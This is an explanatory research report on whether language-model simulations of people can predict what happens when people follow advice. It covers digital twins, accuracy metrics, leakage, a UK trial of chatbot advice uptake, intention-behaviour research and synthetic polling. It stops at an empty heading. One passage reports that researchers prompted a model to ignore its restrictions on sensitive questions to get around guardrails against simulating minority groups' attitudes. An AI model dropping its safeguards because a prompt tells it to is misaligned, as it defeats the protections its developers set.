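# Can language-model simulations of people predict the consequences of following advice?

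## What has to be predicted, and how a simulated person is built

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user supplies. If that text describes a person and ends with a question, the model continues it with an answer that person might give. A simulated person is a language model prompted or trained to answer or act as a particular person or kind of person. Social scientists use simulated people to pilot surveys and experiments, companies use them in market research, and AI developers use them to stand in for chatbot users.

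Most tests of the method have measured how well it predicts what people think or what they would choose. Predicting what happens when someone follows advice is harder, because the simulation must also correctly predict several things that happen after the choice.

### The chain from advice to outcome

Suppose a chatbot tells someone with back pain to do a set of exercises every day. The person has to understand the instructions, decide whether to follow them, and actually do the exercises. Then the back improves, or gets worse, or stays as it was. People drop out all along the way. They misread how often to exercise, or they agree that it is a good idea and never start. The question "would you follow this advice?", put to a real or a simulated person, covers the decision and nothing after it. (The UK trial of chatbot advice described in the next section went back to its participants later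 to ask what they had done.)

The quantity to predict is a difference. Backs often get better by themselves, so the outcome after the advice means little without the outcome the same person would have had otherwise. Call the two pieces of advice A and B, where B may be no advice at all. For person i, the target is

Δᵢ = E[Yᵢ(A)] − E[Yᵢ(B)]

Here Yᵢ(A) is the later outcome, such as a pain score, that person i would have after advice A. E is the expected value, the average over the ways things might turn out for that person.

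The target splits into two factors. Let pᵢ(A) be the probability that the person does the exercises after advice A, and pᵢ(B) the probability after B. Let τᵢ be how much better or worse off the person is for doing them, and bᵢ the outcome if they don't. The expected outcome is then bᵢ + pᵢ(A)τᵢ after advice A and bᵢ + pᵢ(B)τᵢ after advice B. Subtracting one from the other removes bᵢ:

Δᵢ = (pᵢ(A) − pᵢ(B)) × τᵢ

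If B is no advice and the person would never have exercised unprompted, this equals the probability that they act on the advice (uptake) times the effect of acting on it.

The subtraction works only if bᵢ and τᵢ are the same under both pieces of advice, which means that advice affects the outcome only by changing whether the person does the act. This assumption is often roughly true and sometimes clearly false. Advice can frighten or reassure a person who then does nothing. It can also change how well people carry out the act. For example, exercises that come with a warning to stop if it hurts may have a different effect from the same exercises without one. If A and B recommend different acts, each act needs its own effect term, and the target becomes pᵢ(A)τᵢ(A) − pᵢ(B)τᵢ(B), measured from a baseline of doing neither.

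The split is useful because predicting each factor requires different knowledge. Uptake is human behaviour, which simulated people are meant to imitate. The effect of acting on the advice depends on how the person's back responds. A simulated person will readily report how their back feels a month later, but that report draws on what people write about back pain rather than on the condition of a real back.

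A simulator can correctly predict how many people follow advice and its average effect, yet miss everyone it harms. Suppose 100 people receive the same advice and 60 act on it. Of those 60, 50 gain 1 point each on a well-being scale and 10 lose 4 points each. The 40 who did nothing stay where they were. The net gain is 50 − 40 = 10 points, an average of +0.1 across all 100 people. A simulator in which the same 60 people act and each gains a sixth of a point produces the same average, but it shows nobody harmed, when one in six of those who followed the advice ended up worse off.

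A different error comes from estimating uptake and effect separately and multiplying the averages. Suppose the forty who ignored the advice did so because they suspected it would harm them, and following it would in fact have lost them 4 points each. If all 100 people had followed the advice, the average effect would then have been −1.5. Multiplying that by the uptake of 0.6 gives −0.9, so the advice looks harmful on average, when its true average effect is +0.1. People do sometimes know things about their own case, so a simulator needs to predict both uptake and effect correctly for each person, not just their averages.

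### Building a simulated person

The running example here is a set of simulated Americans. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built one simulation for each of 1,052 real adults. Each participant first spoke for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which used a script sociologists had written for another project. It covered life history, work, health, money and politics, and participants' side of the transcript averaged about 6,500 words. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances), filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments taken from published studies. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The first simulations ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers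 rebuilt them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for a later revision of the paper.

A simulated person starts with a persona prompt, the text that tells the model whom to imitate. The shortest kind lists a few demographic facts. Park and colleagues used political ideology, party, race, gender and age for their comparison group. A longer kind is a paragraph in which people describe themselves. A full interview transcript or a record of the person's past answers is longer still. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions each, which took an average of 2.4 hours per person, and published the answers so that others could build simulations from them. A simulation made from this much material about one real, identified person is called a digital twin.

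More detail makes a simulated person more precise, and it also matters because a bare demographic prompt carries unintended meaning. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, point out that naming a person's race may steer the model towards text about race, such as a blog post, as well as text by people of that race. Hinting at race through a first name brings in other associations, for instance with income. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, describe the same problem in terms of causal inference, noting that a prompt that changes someone's age to 65 may also change the retirement status, health and income that the model attributes to them. This matters for simulating advice because a researcher who swaps advice A for advice B in the prompt wants everything else about the person to stay fixed.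 If A is "see a doctor today" and B is "wait a week", the model may well treat the person who got A as sicker to begin with.

The question or scenario follows the persona. The revised version of the Park study uses a short prompt that instructs the model to "answer each survey question exactly as this person would", supplies the interview or other material, and then lists no more than four questions with their answer options. The model must answer each question by repeating one of its options word for word. In experiments with several stages, the researchers appended a description of what the simulated person had already read and chosen. A simulation of advice would put the advice after the persona and then ask what the person does. The model has to use general patterns to fill in anything the prompt leaves out, such as a busy week or a sceptical spouse, and no time passes between the advice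 and the act.

The model then writes its answer one piece of text at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next piece, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. The evidence is against using the share of runs in which the simulated person acts as an unchecked estimate of the real person's probability of acting. When Park and colleagues ran the interview simulations twice on Opus 5.5, the survey answers matched 96% of the time, while the people themselves matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time. With GPT-4o, the simulations repeated themselves about as often as people did, so the variation between runs depends heavily on the model. Asking the model for probabilities directly looks better, at least for survey questions. In a subset of 200 participants, the stated probabilities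 agreed closely with how often the answers turned out to be right.

The alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's internal parameters to make real human responses more probable. The Park team fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' answers and tested it on participants it had not trained on. Given both the interview and the person's other survey answers, it got 75.2% of survey questions right, compared with 69.0% before fine-tuning and 72.8% for the much larger Opus 5.5 prompted with the same material. Fine-tuned on demographic facts alone, it got only 62.2% right, so most of the benefit still came from knowing about the individual. However, the training data included other people's answers to the test questions, and no such answers exist for advice that no one has yet received.

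The makers of commercial models have already fine-tuned them to be helpful assistants, and Anthis and colleagues warn that this can make simulated people unrealistically agreeable. If so, simulated people would probably follow advice more often than real people do.

### What the 85% means

The best-known result of the 2024 version of the Park study is that the interview simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The simulations matched 68.85% of the answers, and the participants matched 81.25% of their own when asked again. The 85% is the first figure divided by the second. This adjustment is reasonable because nobody can be expected to predict an answer that the person changes within two weeks.

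The revision drops 27 questions that more or less repeated ones from the interview. On the remaining 150, the ratio is 0.88 with Opus 5.5 and 0.83 with GPT-4o. Adding the person's other survey answers to the interview raises the Opus ratio to 0.92.

These ratios sound higher than they are, because a method that ignores who it is simulating can already score well above zero. On a set of 132 questions for which the revision reports the comparison, giving every participant the sample's most common answer was right 57.2% of the time. The interview simulations were right 68.2% of the time, and participants' retest answers matched their original ones 78.8% of the time. Giving the most common answer therefore scores about 0.73 on the ratio scale, and the interview simulations closed about half the gap between that baseline and the retest.

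The ratio can also exceed 1, so a ratio of 1 would not mean perfect prediction. If someone randomly answers yes to a question 80% of the time, two of their answers will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A simulator that always predicts yes will be right with probability 0.80, for a ratio of about 1.18. In practice, the retest is probably a fairly demanding standard for attitudes, since Park and colleagues found signs that people partly remembered their first answers.

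The interviews contained more information about people's survey answers than about their choices in the economic games. By the team's count, the average person stated the answer to about one in ten survey questions during the interview, and stated or implied the answer to about four in ten. Nobody stated how they would play the games, and there was a basis for inferring it in only about one case in twenty. On the games, the interview simulations came no closer to people's choices than guessing the average choice for everybody. Deciding whether to follow a new piece of advice seems more like playing the games than answering the survey, unless the interview touches on the subject of the advice.

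Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, the team's summary of the 2024 work, says that such architectures "must cover some distance before their use is reliable". Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, though the study's design and first analyses predate the company.

### Four things a simulation can match

"Accurate" can mean at least four things. A simulation can match an average, a distribution (how many people give each answer or have each outcome), an individual, or a treatment effect, which is the difference in an outcome caused by giving people one thing instead of another. The table applies these four meanings to the 100-person example, assuming everyone would have scored 5 without the advice, and to the Opus 5.5 simulations that were given both interviews and survey answers.

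| What is matched | In the 100-person example | Park and colleagues, simulations with interviews and surveys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | Mean score of 5.1 after the advice | Average answers off by 0.16 standard deviations per question |
| Distribution | Fifty people at 6, forty at 5, ten at 1 | Answers 0.87 times as spread out as people's |
| Individual | Which ten people are at 1 | 72.8% of answers right, against 79.5% for people's own retest |
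| Treatment effect | +0.1 compared with no advice | Effects typically 4.9 times too large, over five experiments |

A simulator can get one row right and still get the others wrong. It could predict an average of 5.1 both with and without the advice, so that the average is right but the estimated effect of the advice is wrong. It could also correctly predict that ten people end up at 1 but pick the wrong ten. The distribution would then be correct, but any warning based on the predictions would go to people who didn't need it.

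Real data show the same separation. The public General Social Survey from 2022 matched the distribution of the participants' answers more closely than any of the simulations did, but it predicted individuals' answers much less accurately. Predicting the survey's most common answer for everyone was right 56.3% of the time, compared with 71.8% on the same questions for the simulations given interviews and surveys. Zhang and Ma found that digital twins had an accuracy of around 70%, but their question-by-question correlations with real people were mostly below 0.30. A later section discusses this gap.

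The percentage of correct predictions is especially misleading when the outcome is rare. In the 100-person example, a simulator that predicts "not harmed" for everybody is correct for 90 of them.

A simulation can rank treatment effects correctly and still get their sizes wrong. Across the five experiments, the simulated effects correlated at 0.92 with the human ones, though five is a very small number for a correlation. Experiments with bigger effects on people generally had bigger effects on the simulations too, but the sizes were far off. Getting the order right may be enough for choosing which of several messages to test first. Weighing the benefit of advice against its downsides also requires accurate sizes.

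Each participant in a trial gets advice A or advice B, so nobody observes the outcome they would have had with the other. A trial can therefore show the average effect and the distribution of outcomes under each piece of advice, but generally not Δᵢ for a particular person. In the example, we know that ten people are harmed only because we assumed it. With real people, a researcher would have to look for groups that do worse on average with the advice than without it.

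### Leakage

A simulation can also score well because of leakage, which means that the result it is asked to predict, or something close to it, was in the model's training data. If that data included the report of a trial in which people followed some advice and lost weight, the model can repeat that result without representing anything about how people respond to advice. It can't do the same for advice that has no published trial.

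The risk depends on what is being matched. The interviews in the Park study have never been public, so it is unlikely that either model had memorised which participant said what. The five experiments are more exposed, because the original papers appeared between 2015 and 2017, long before the models. One of these experiments, which originally found that people were more willing to harm a stranger for money if the stranger was described in dehumanising terms, offers a partial check. Park's participants showed almost no such effect, and neither did the interview simulations, but the simulations built from demographic facts did. If the interview simulations had been repeating the published finding, they should have shown the effect too. This is mildly reassuring, but it is only one experiment. The exposure is wider in Toubia and colleagues' data, because the tasks held back for testing are mostly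 classic experiments on judgement and choice. The participants' individual answers have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on those too.

Answers can also get into a simulation through the prompt. The Park team therefore removed the 27 questions that overlapped with the interview; keeping them would have raised the accuracy of the Opus 5.5 simulations by 2.9 percentage points. Researchers can find this overlap fairly easily by searching the prompt, but they usually cannot search a commercial model's training data. The cleanest test of a simulator is therefore to compare its predictions with human results that did not exist when the model's training ended.

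## What people do with advice from a chatbot

To judge simulations of people who receive advice, we need to know what real people do with it. The best evidence so far is a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. About three quarters of the people who got personal advice from a chatbot later said they had followed it. But on average, they were doing no better at that point than people who had chatted with it about a hobby.

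### The UK trial

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 UK adults online in July 2025. Each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping. The participants then talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of the chatbot. Eight gave personal advice and covered every combination of three settings, a 2×2×2 design. The chatbot's safety instructions were either brief or extensive, its other instructions called for either general advice or specific, actionable steps, and it either did or did not receive the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth version, the control, people talked about a hobby or interest. Every group had a conversation,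 so the trial compares personal advice with friendly chat but can't show how either compares with doing nothing.

A second model screened every message, and the chatbot replaced any that looked harmful. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of all messages potentially contained harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these. The trial therefore shows what people do with mostly sensible advice and provides almost no evidence about what happens to people who follow bad advice.

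Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants reported whether they had followed the advice. In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had, compared with 59.5% in the control group, whose hobby chatbot had no instructions to give advice but made suggestions anyway. Of the three settings, only personal information clearly changed how many people followed the advice, with 73.6% doing so without it and 77.7% with it. Telling the chatbot to give specific steps made no detectable difference.

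### Who followed the advice

People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. GPT-4o graded the main piece of advice in each conversation for how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take, and the researchers combined the three grades into one score. Uptake stayed above 60% even when the stakes were high. The estimated trend was slightly downward, with a 95% interval that only just included zero, so people may have been a little more careful when more was at stake. Most conversations were about fairly low-stakes matters, though, so the result may not extend to life-changing decisions.

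Uptake was highest for problems of middling severity. It was lowest, at 62%, for problems that people themselves rated as very severe. By topic, it was 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers, and only the difference between health and careers was statistically clear. (All three figures are below the overall 75.6%, so the topic analysis presumably counts people differently.)

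Religious believers, younger people and more experienced chatbot users followed the advice more often. Religion had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.49 in log-odds. Near the overall rate, that is the difference between roughly 71% and 80% of people following the advice. Gender and education made no clear difference. We don't know why these groups differ. Those who followed advice more often may trust chatbots more, bring problems that are easier to act on, or talk to the chatbot in a way that gets better advice.

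Demographics, severity and stakes do little to predict who will follow advice. Luettgau and colleagues compared their statistical models on WAIC, which estimates a model's prediction error on new data (lower is better). A model with no predictors scored 1,028, and the best model using these characteristics scored 1,012. In a separate comparison, a model using only features of the conversation scored 1,064. Adding the ratings people gave the advice straight after the conversation, including whether they intended to follow it, lowered the score to 966. A persona prompt containing only demographic facts leaves out most of what predicted uptake in this study.

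### What happened to their well-being

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health, sleep, work and social life into one well-being score, on which one unit is roughly a standard deviation. Straight after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the control group. At follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. The control group had talked about hobbies, which gave them a short lift, so the early difference doesn't necessarily mean the advice left anyone feeling worse than before. Participants whose chatbot had their personal information scored 0.05 higher at follow-up than those whose chatbot lacked it, which only brought them level with the control group.

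Within the advice groups, well-being at follow-up had improved by 0.11 more among people who said they had followed the advice than among those who said they hadn't. Those who said they had followed it also agreed more strongly, by about one point on a five-point scale, that the advice had made them feel better. These differences alone don't show that the advice worked for those who took it.

That doesn't follow, because nobody randomised who followed the advice. As before, let bᵢ be the outcome person i would have without acting on the advice, and τᵢ the effect of acting on it. A follower's outcome is bᵢ + τᵢ and a non-follower's is bᵢ, so the difference between the two group averages is

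E[τᵢ | followed] + (E[bᵢ | followed] − E[bᵢ | did not follow])

The first term is the effect of the advice on those who took it. The term in brackets is the difference that would exist between those who took the advice and those who didn't even if the advice had no effect. Someone who is ready to make changes in their life may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better in three weeks without it. Someone who wants to please the researchers may report that they followed the advice and that they feel better.

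The control group's results make this explanation more likely. People who followed the hobby chatbot's suggestions improved by 0.17 more than those who didn't, a gap at least as large as the one for personal advice. They also rated the suggestions about one point higher for making them feel better. Acting on almost any suggestion may be good for people, but there is no sign that the content of the personal advice helped.

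Personal information, which the researchers did randomise, provides another check. It raised uptake by 4.1 percentage points and well-being by 0.05. If it improved well-being only by getting more people to act, acting would have to be worth 0.05/0.041, or about 1.2 units. That is hard to believe, because it is more than ten times the gap between followers and non-followers. Either personal information helped in some other way, such as by making the conversation more pleasant or the advice better, or chance distorted one of these two small estimates. If it did help in another way, a simulator that calculates the benefit of advice as uptake times the effect of acting would get this case wrong.

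The researchers also counted the people who got worse, using two short screening questionnaires, one for depression and one for anxiety. In every condition, about 6–8% of participants went from below the clinical threshold to at or above it, and the rates of clear worsening in symptoms were also similar. Because the control group worsened at similar rates, most of these cases are probably the ordinary ups and downs of a few weeks rather than effects of the advice. However, the control group had only about 240 people at follow-up, with 15 to 20 such cases, so the trial could easily have missed a small number of people whom the advice harmed.

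### What "I followed it" leaves open

Nobody checked what the participants did. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people may have misremembered or given the answer they thought was expected. This also makes the control group's 59.5% uptake hard to interpret. Suggestions about hobbies may be pleasant and easy to follow, or many people may say yes to this question whatever they did.

A yes can also mean very different amounts of action. A 20-minute conversation may contain several suggestions, and someone who tried one of them once could truthfully say they had followed the advice. Reported uptake was higher after conversations in which more of the chatbot's messages contained advice. We would expect this if trying one suggestion is enough for a yes, but the study didn't vary the amount of advice independently, so there may be other reasons.

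Some people would have acted anyway. Someone who already meant to see a doctor still counts as having followed the chatbot's advice to see one. We can't tell from the control group how many such people there were, because its 59.5% refers to different acts, such as trying a new game. The share of people who acted because of the advice is therefore probably well below 75.6%.

The comparison between chatbots with and without personal information is more reliable. People in both groups had much the same reasons to misremember or exaggerate, so most of the error should cancel out.

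### Five days with a personalised chatbot

*Tailored to you*, a later study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, looked at personalisation over repeated conversations. People talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, and the analysis covered 992 people who completed all five sessions. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot given no information about them, one given summaries of their earlier conversations, or one given a profile built from a long survey they had filled in beforehand.

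After each session, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that they would act on that day's advice. On the first day, ratings were 0.34 points lower with the memory-based chatbot and 0.39 points lower with the survey-based one than with the unpersonalised chatbot. Ratings then rose by about 0.08 points a day in the unpersonalised group and faster in the survey group. In the fitted trends, the gap between these two groups had shrunk by roughly half by the last day.

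Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found it intrusive when a chatbot they had only just met seemed to know them. This can't explain the memory group's result, because on the first day that group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to remember. It differed from the unpersonalised chatbot only in its instructions, which told it to personalise its responses, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. This suggests that changing the wording of a chatbot's instructions can noticeably shift how willing people say they are to act. The daily rise may also reflect the assigned topics, which ran from drawing up a "blueprint" for a healthy relationship to planning a difficult conversation. People may find it easier to act on advice about the latter.

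Personalisation had no detectable effect on how close people felt to the chatbot or on whether they accepted impossible suggestions from it in a final test. Over the week, though, people who used the unpersonalised or memory-based chatbot became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those in the survey group did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. If this decline lasts, it is a consequence of receiving advice, whether or not people follow it.

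Personal information raised uptake in the UK and lowered it here, but the two studies measured different things. Akbulut and colleagues call their rating "advice uptake", although it records what people said they would do, whereas the UK participants reported what they had done. Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, criticise the same substitution in a climate study of nearly 8,000 people, which was presented as being about motivating action but measured intentions. The same mistake is easy to make in simulation studies.

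### From intention to action

Psychologists have studied the gap between intention and action for decades, mostly in health. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) brings together meta-analyses covering 465 tests in which people stated an intention and researchers measured the behaviour later. The average correlation was 0.42, so differences in intention accounted for about 18% (0.42 squared) of the variation in behaviour between people. For exercise alone, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies.

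The correlation falls to 0.22 when the analysis controls for what people were already doing. Intentions predict behaviour partly because some people, such as runners who plan to keep running, intend to continue what they already do. Following advice usually means doing something new, so the lower figure may better reflect how well intentions predict whether people will follow it.

Another measure of the gap is the share of people who intend to act but don't. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that puts this share at 46% for physical activity. At that rate, only 54% of the people in the UK trial who intended to follow the advice would have done so. In fact, 75.6% of all participants, whatever they intended, said they had followed it. Chatbot advice may often be easier to follow than a regular exercise routine, but the comparison also suggests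 that participants could say "I followed it" after doing fairly little.

Intentions also change from day to day. Jekauc and colleagues describe research in which at least half of the variation in people's intentions to exercise came from changes within the same person over time. Conner and Norman report a study in which intentions correlated with later behaviour at 0.60 among people with stable intentions, but at only 0.27 among people with unstable ones. Asking a simulated person once what they intend to do doesn't show whether their intention is stable.

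All of this evidence is correlational. Webb and Sheeran (2006) tested whether changing intentions changes behaviour in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, a meta-analysis of 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. Later meta-analyses, which Conner and Norman summarise, also found that behaviour changed less than intentions, though the gap varied. In 11 experiments on physical activity, intentions rose by 0.45 and behaviour by 0.15. In 25 experiments on physical activity or healthy eating, the figures were 0.64 and 0.41.

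However, a simulator can't predict behaviour by applying a fixed discount to intentions. Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments in which the treatment changed intentions by only 0.07 standard deviations but changed behaviour by 0.20. Some treatments must change behaviour in other ways, for example by making people more confident that they can do it. So people could give the same answers to "would you follow this?" for two pieces of advice, yet act on one more than the other.

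In the UK trial, stated intention strongly predicted reported uptake. Each additional point on the intention rating was associated with nearly double the odds of reportedly following the advice (a 0.66 increase in log-odds), holding the other ratings constant. Compared with the overall rate of 75.6%, someone who rated their intention one point higher would have about an 86% chance of reporting that they followed the advice, and someone one point lower about 62%. These figures may overstate the link between intention and action, because both measures are self-reports by the same person, and people like to appear consistent.

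### Results for a simulator to reproduce

A simulator of advice should reproduce both the overall rates and the differences between conditions, including those close to zero. Small effects are likely to be the hardest to match. If a simulator exaggerated effects about fivefold, as the simulations by Park's team typically did, the 4-point effect of personal information would become about 20 points. The UK results have been public since November 2025, so newer models may have learned them in training. None of the results from the two chatbot studies in the table is based on a record of what people did.

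| Quantity | Human result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported uptake of personal advice | 75.6% | Luettgau and colleagues |
| Reported uptake of hobby suggestions | 59.5% | Luettgau and colleagues |
| Effect of personal information on reported uptake | +4.1 percentage points | Luettgau and colleagues |
| Effect on uptake of instructing the chatbot to give specific steps | None detectable | Luettgau and colleagues |
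| Reported uptake of high-stakes advice | Above 60%, no clear trend with stakes | Luettgau and colleagues |
| Change in the odds of uptake per point of stated intention | About 1.9 times higher | Luettgau and colleagues |
| Well-being after personal advice compared with hobby chat | 0.09 lower at once, 0.02 lower after 2–3 weeks | Luettgau and colleagues |
| Extra improvement among followers after 2–3 weeks | 0.11 for personal advice, 0.17 for hobby suggestions | Luettgau and colleagues |
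| People newly above a clinical threshold | About 6–8% in every condition | Luettgau and colleagues |
| Effect of personalisation on first-day willingness to act | 0.34–0.39 points lower out of 7 | Akbulut and colleagues |
| Behaviour change when intentions rise by 0.66 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations | Webb and Sheeran |

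## Simulated survey respondents: averages, subgroups and minority answers

Opinion surveys are the easiest way to test simulated people, because researchers can compare simulated answers directly with real ones without waiting for a later outcome. On a few frequently polled political questions, simulated samples now come about as close to the public's answers as a second poll would. They do much worse on new questions and on subgroups, and they often miss answers that few people give. Missing these answers may be the most serious fault for predicting the effects of advice, because the people whom a piece of advice would harm are usually a minority.

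### How a silicon sample is run and scored

A silicon sample is a set of simulated people that stands in for a survey sample. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, describe a typical procedure. The survey company Verasight first questioned 2,000 American adults. Morris and Leff then turned each person's recorded traits into a short persona prompt, such as one for a 39-year-old Hispanic man in Florida with some college education, a middle income, moderate views and a 2024 vote for Donald Trump. For each person and question, they sent OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the persona prompt, the question and its answer options. This produced a table of simulated answers to compare with the real ones.

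Morris and Leff also had to prompt the model to ignore any restrictions on sensitive questions, to get around guardrails against generating attitudes for minority groups. A model's safety training can therefore interfere with simulating those groups at all.

Researchers usually score simulated surveys by mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between the simulated and human percentages across answer options. Even a second human survey would not score zero, because samples vary by chance. If half the population gives an answer, a random sample of 1,000 people misses that share by about 1.3 percentage points on average. An error much larger than this comes from the model, so simulating more people can't remove it.

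Another way to score a simulation is to compare it with a simple guess. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of survey answers, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other tasks, and scored 45 models on how well they predicted the distribution of human answers. If P is the human distribution, Q the simulated one and U a uniform guess that gives every option the same probability, the score is

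S = 100 × (1 − Σ|P − Q| / Σ|P − U|)

A perfect match scores 100, and a simulation no better than the uniform guess scores 0. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8, so its errors were on average about 59% as large as those of the uniform guess. All 45 models date from 2025 or earlier.

### The first studies

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*. They gave a model people's traits and asked it to predict how those people had voted. This was a favourable test because the traits included party and ideology, which strongly influence how people vote. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) covered many more topics, comparing the distributions of model and human answers to 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) point out in *Silicon Samples Match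 the Answers but Not the Respondents* that this comparison takes one question at a time and involves no individual respondents.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as different people, rating how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. But the simulated ratings varied less than the human ones, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. The regression coefficients, which show how much answers differ with a trait such as age when other traits stay the same, were also often wrong.

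Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) observe that later work has generally cited this study as an example of success, which suggests that researchers mostly remembered the averages. For advice, the coefficients matter at least as much as the averages. In the UK trial, religious believers and younger people followed the chatbot's advice more often, and a simulator could get the overall rate right while getting these differences wrong.

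### Familiar questions and new ones

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulated ones fail. Its reports are still useful because they describe their methods in detail, and the June 2026 one, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), was an attempt to build the best simulation possible. Morris, Leff and Enns started with the records of 1,000 people from US Census data, then used statistical models fitted to about 15,000 Verasight interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their finances and news habits. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then took each profile as input and assigned a probability to every possible answer to 16 questions.

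The average error was 6.6 points. It was 1.8 points for the party people would support in congressional elections and 2.1 for approval of President Trump, both close to the error a second human poll would have. But it was 8.8 points for statehood for Washington, DC, 11.0 for a question about the federal budget and 12.8 for whether people had heard about recent US military action in Venezuela, which happened after the model was trained. Increasing the sample from 500 simulated people to 5,000 reduced the average error by only 0.1 points.

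The most accurate results are also the most exposed to leakage. Pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump's approval, so the model may partly be recalling the national figure. A simple regression would probably also do well on these two questions because, according to Morris and colleagues, party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variation in answers.

Morris and Leff's earlier test covered a wider range of subjects. Across 52 single-answer questions, GPT-5.2's average error was 14.5 points. It was lowest for politics, at 12.1, and highest for health care, at 23.4. The simulation was off by 2.5 points on whether it is acceptable to restrict Black Lives Matter protests, but by 30 points on whether people had personally experienced inadequate medical care. Whether someone follows medical advice probably depends more on experiences like that than on how they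 vote.

Pew Research Center also polls real people and considers this essential, but it is a separate organisation and reached a similar conclusion. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that synthetic surveys using digital twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Their chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Elections provide a check that doesn't rely on a pollster's own survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic polls missed the margins in 14 Senate races in 2026 by more than polling averages did.

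The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models simulate people better, so developers can't assume that they do. In SimBench, scores rose steadily with model size, and across eight models they correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. However, *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that smaller OpenAI models simulated people slightly better than larger ones, with average scores of 60.3 and 56.5. On the questions in its first report, Verasight found that o3 and GPT-5 did worse than the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini. Results for step-by-step reasoning are also mixed. It reduced the average error in the June 2026 report from about 8.0 to 6.7 points, but in SimBench it lowered GPT-4.1's score from 34.9 to 33.1.

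### A 90/10 question simulated as 99/1

Suppose that, in a survey of 1,000 people, 900 say they would take health advice from a chatbot and 100 say they would not. A simulated sample of the same size produces 990 yeses and 10 noes. The error is 9 points on each answer, which is smaller than GPT-5.2's average error in the Verasight test. The SimBench score is 100 × (1 − 0.18/0.8) = 77.5, nearly double the best model's average. But the simulation produces only a tenth as many noes as the survey.

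As with the rare harms in the 100-person example, the percentage of correct answers is misleading here. This simulator would match 89.2% of the real answers even if it assigned its "no" answers at random. A simulator that randomly assigned "no" to 10% of respondents would reproduce the distribution exactly but match only 82% of the answers.

Running more simulations doesn't solve the problem. A sample of 10,000 would contain 100 noes, which is enough to study as a group, but they would still make up only 1% of the sample. They also might not resemble the real people who say no. If a no meant that some advice had made the person worse off, the simulation would understate the risk by a factor of ten.

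On questions in the 2,000-person Verasight survey that allowed several answers, GPT-5.2 never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of people had chosen. Models also tend to leave out "don't know" answers. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes Verasight's finding that even the best model in its first test almost never gave this answer, although about 3% of people did. Someone who is unsure about a piece of advice may well behave differently from someone who has decided for or against it.

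On the single-answer questions, Morris and Leff found that GPT-5.2 overestimated rare answers on average and underestimated common ones. They suggest that the model spreads its answers more evenly when it is uncertain. The average for rare answers can be too high even when many of them nearly disappear, because a rare answer's share has little room to fall and a lot of room to rise. Suppose ten questions each have an answer given by 10% of people. If a simulator puts that answer at 1% on eight questions and 60% on the other two, its average is 12.8%, which is too high even though the simulator greatly underestimated the answer on most questions.

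### Why minority answers disappear

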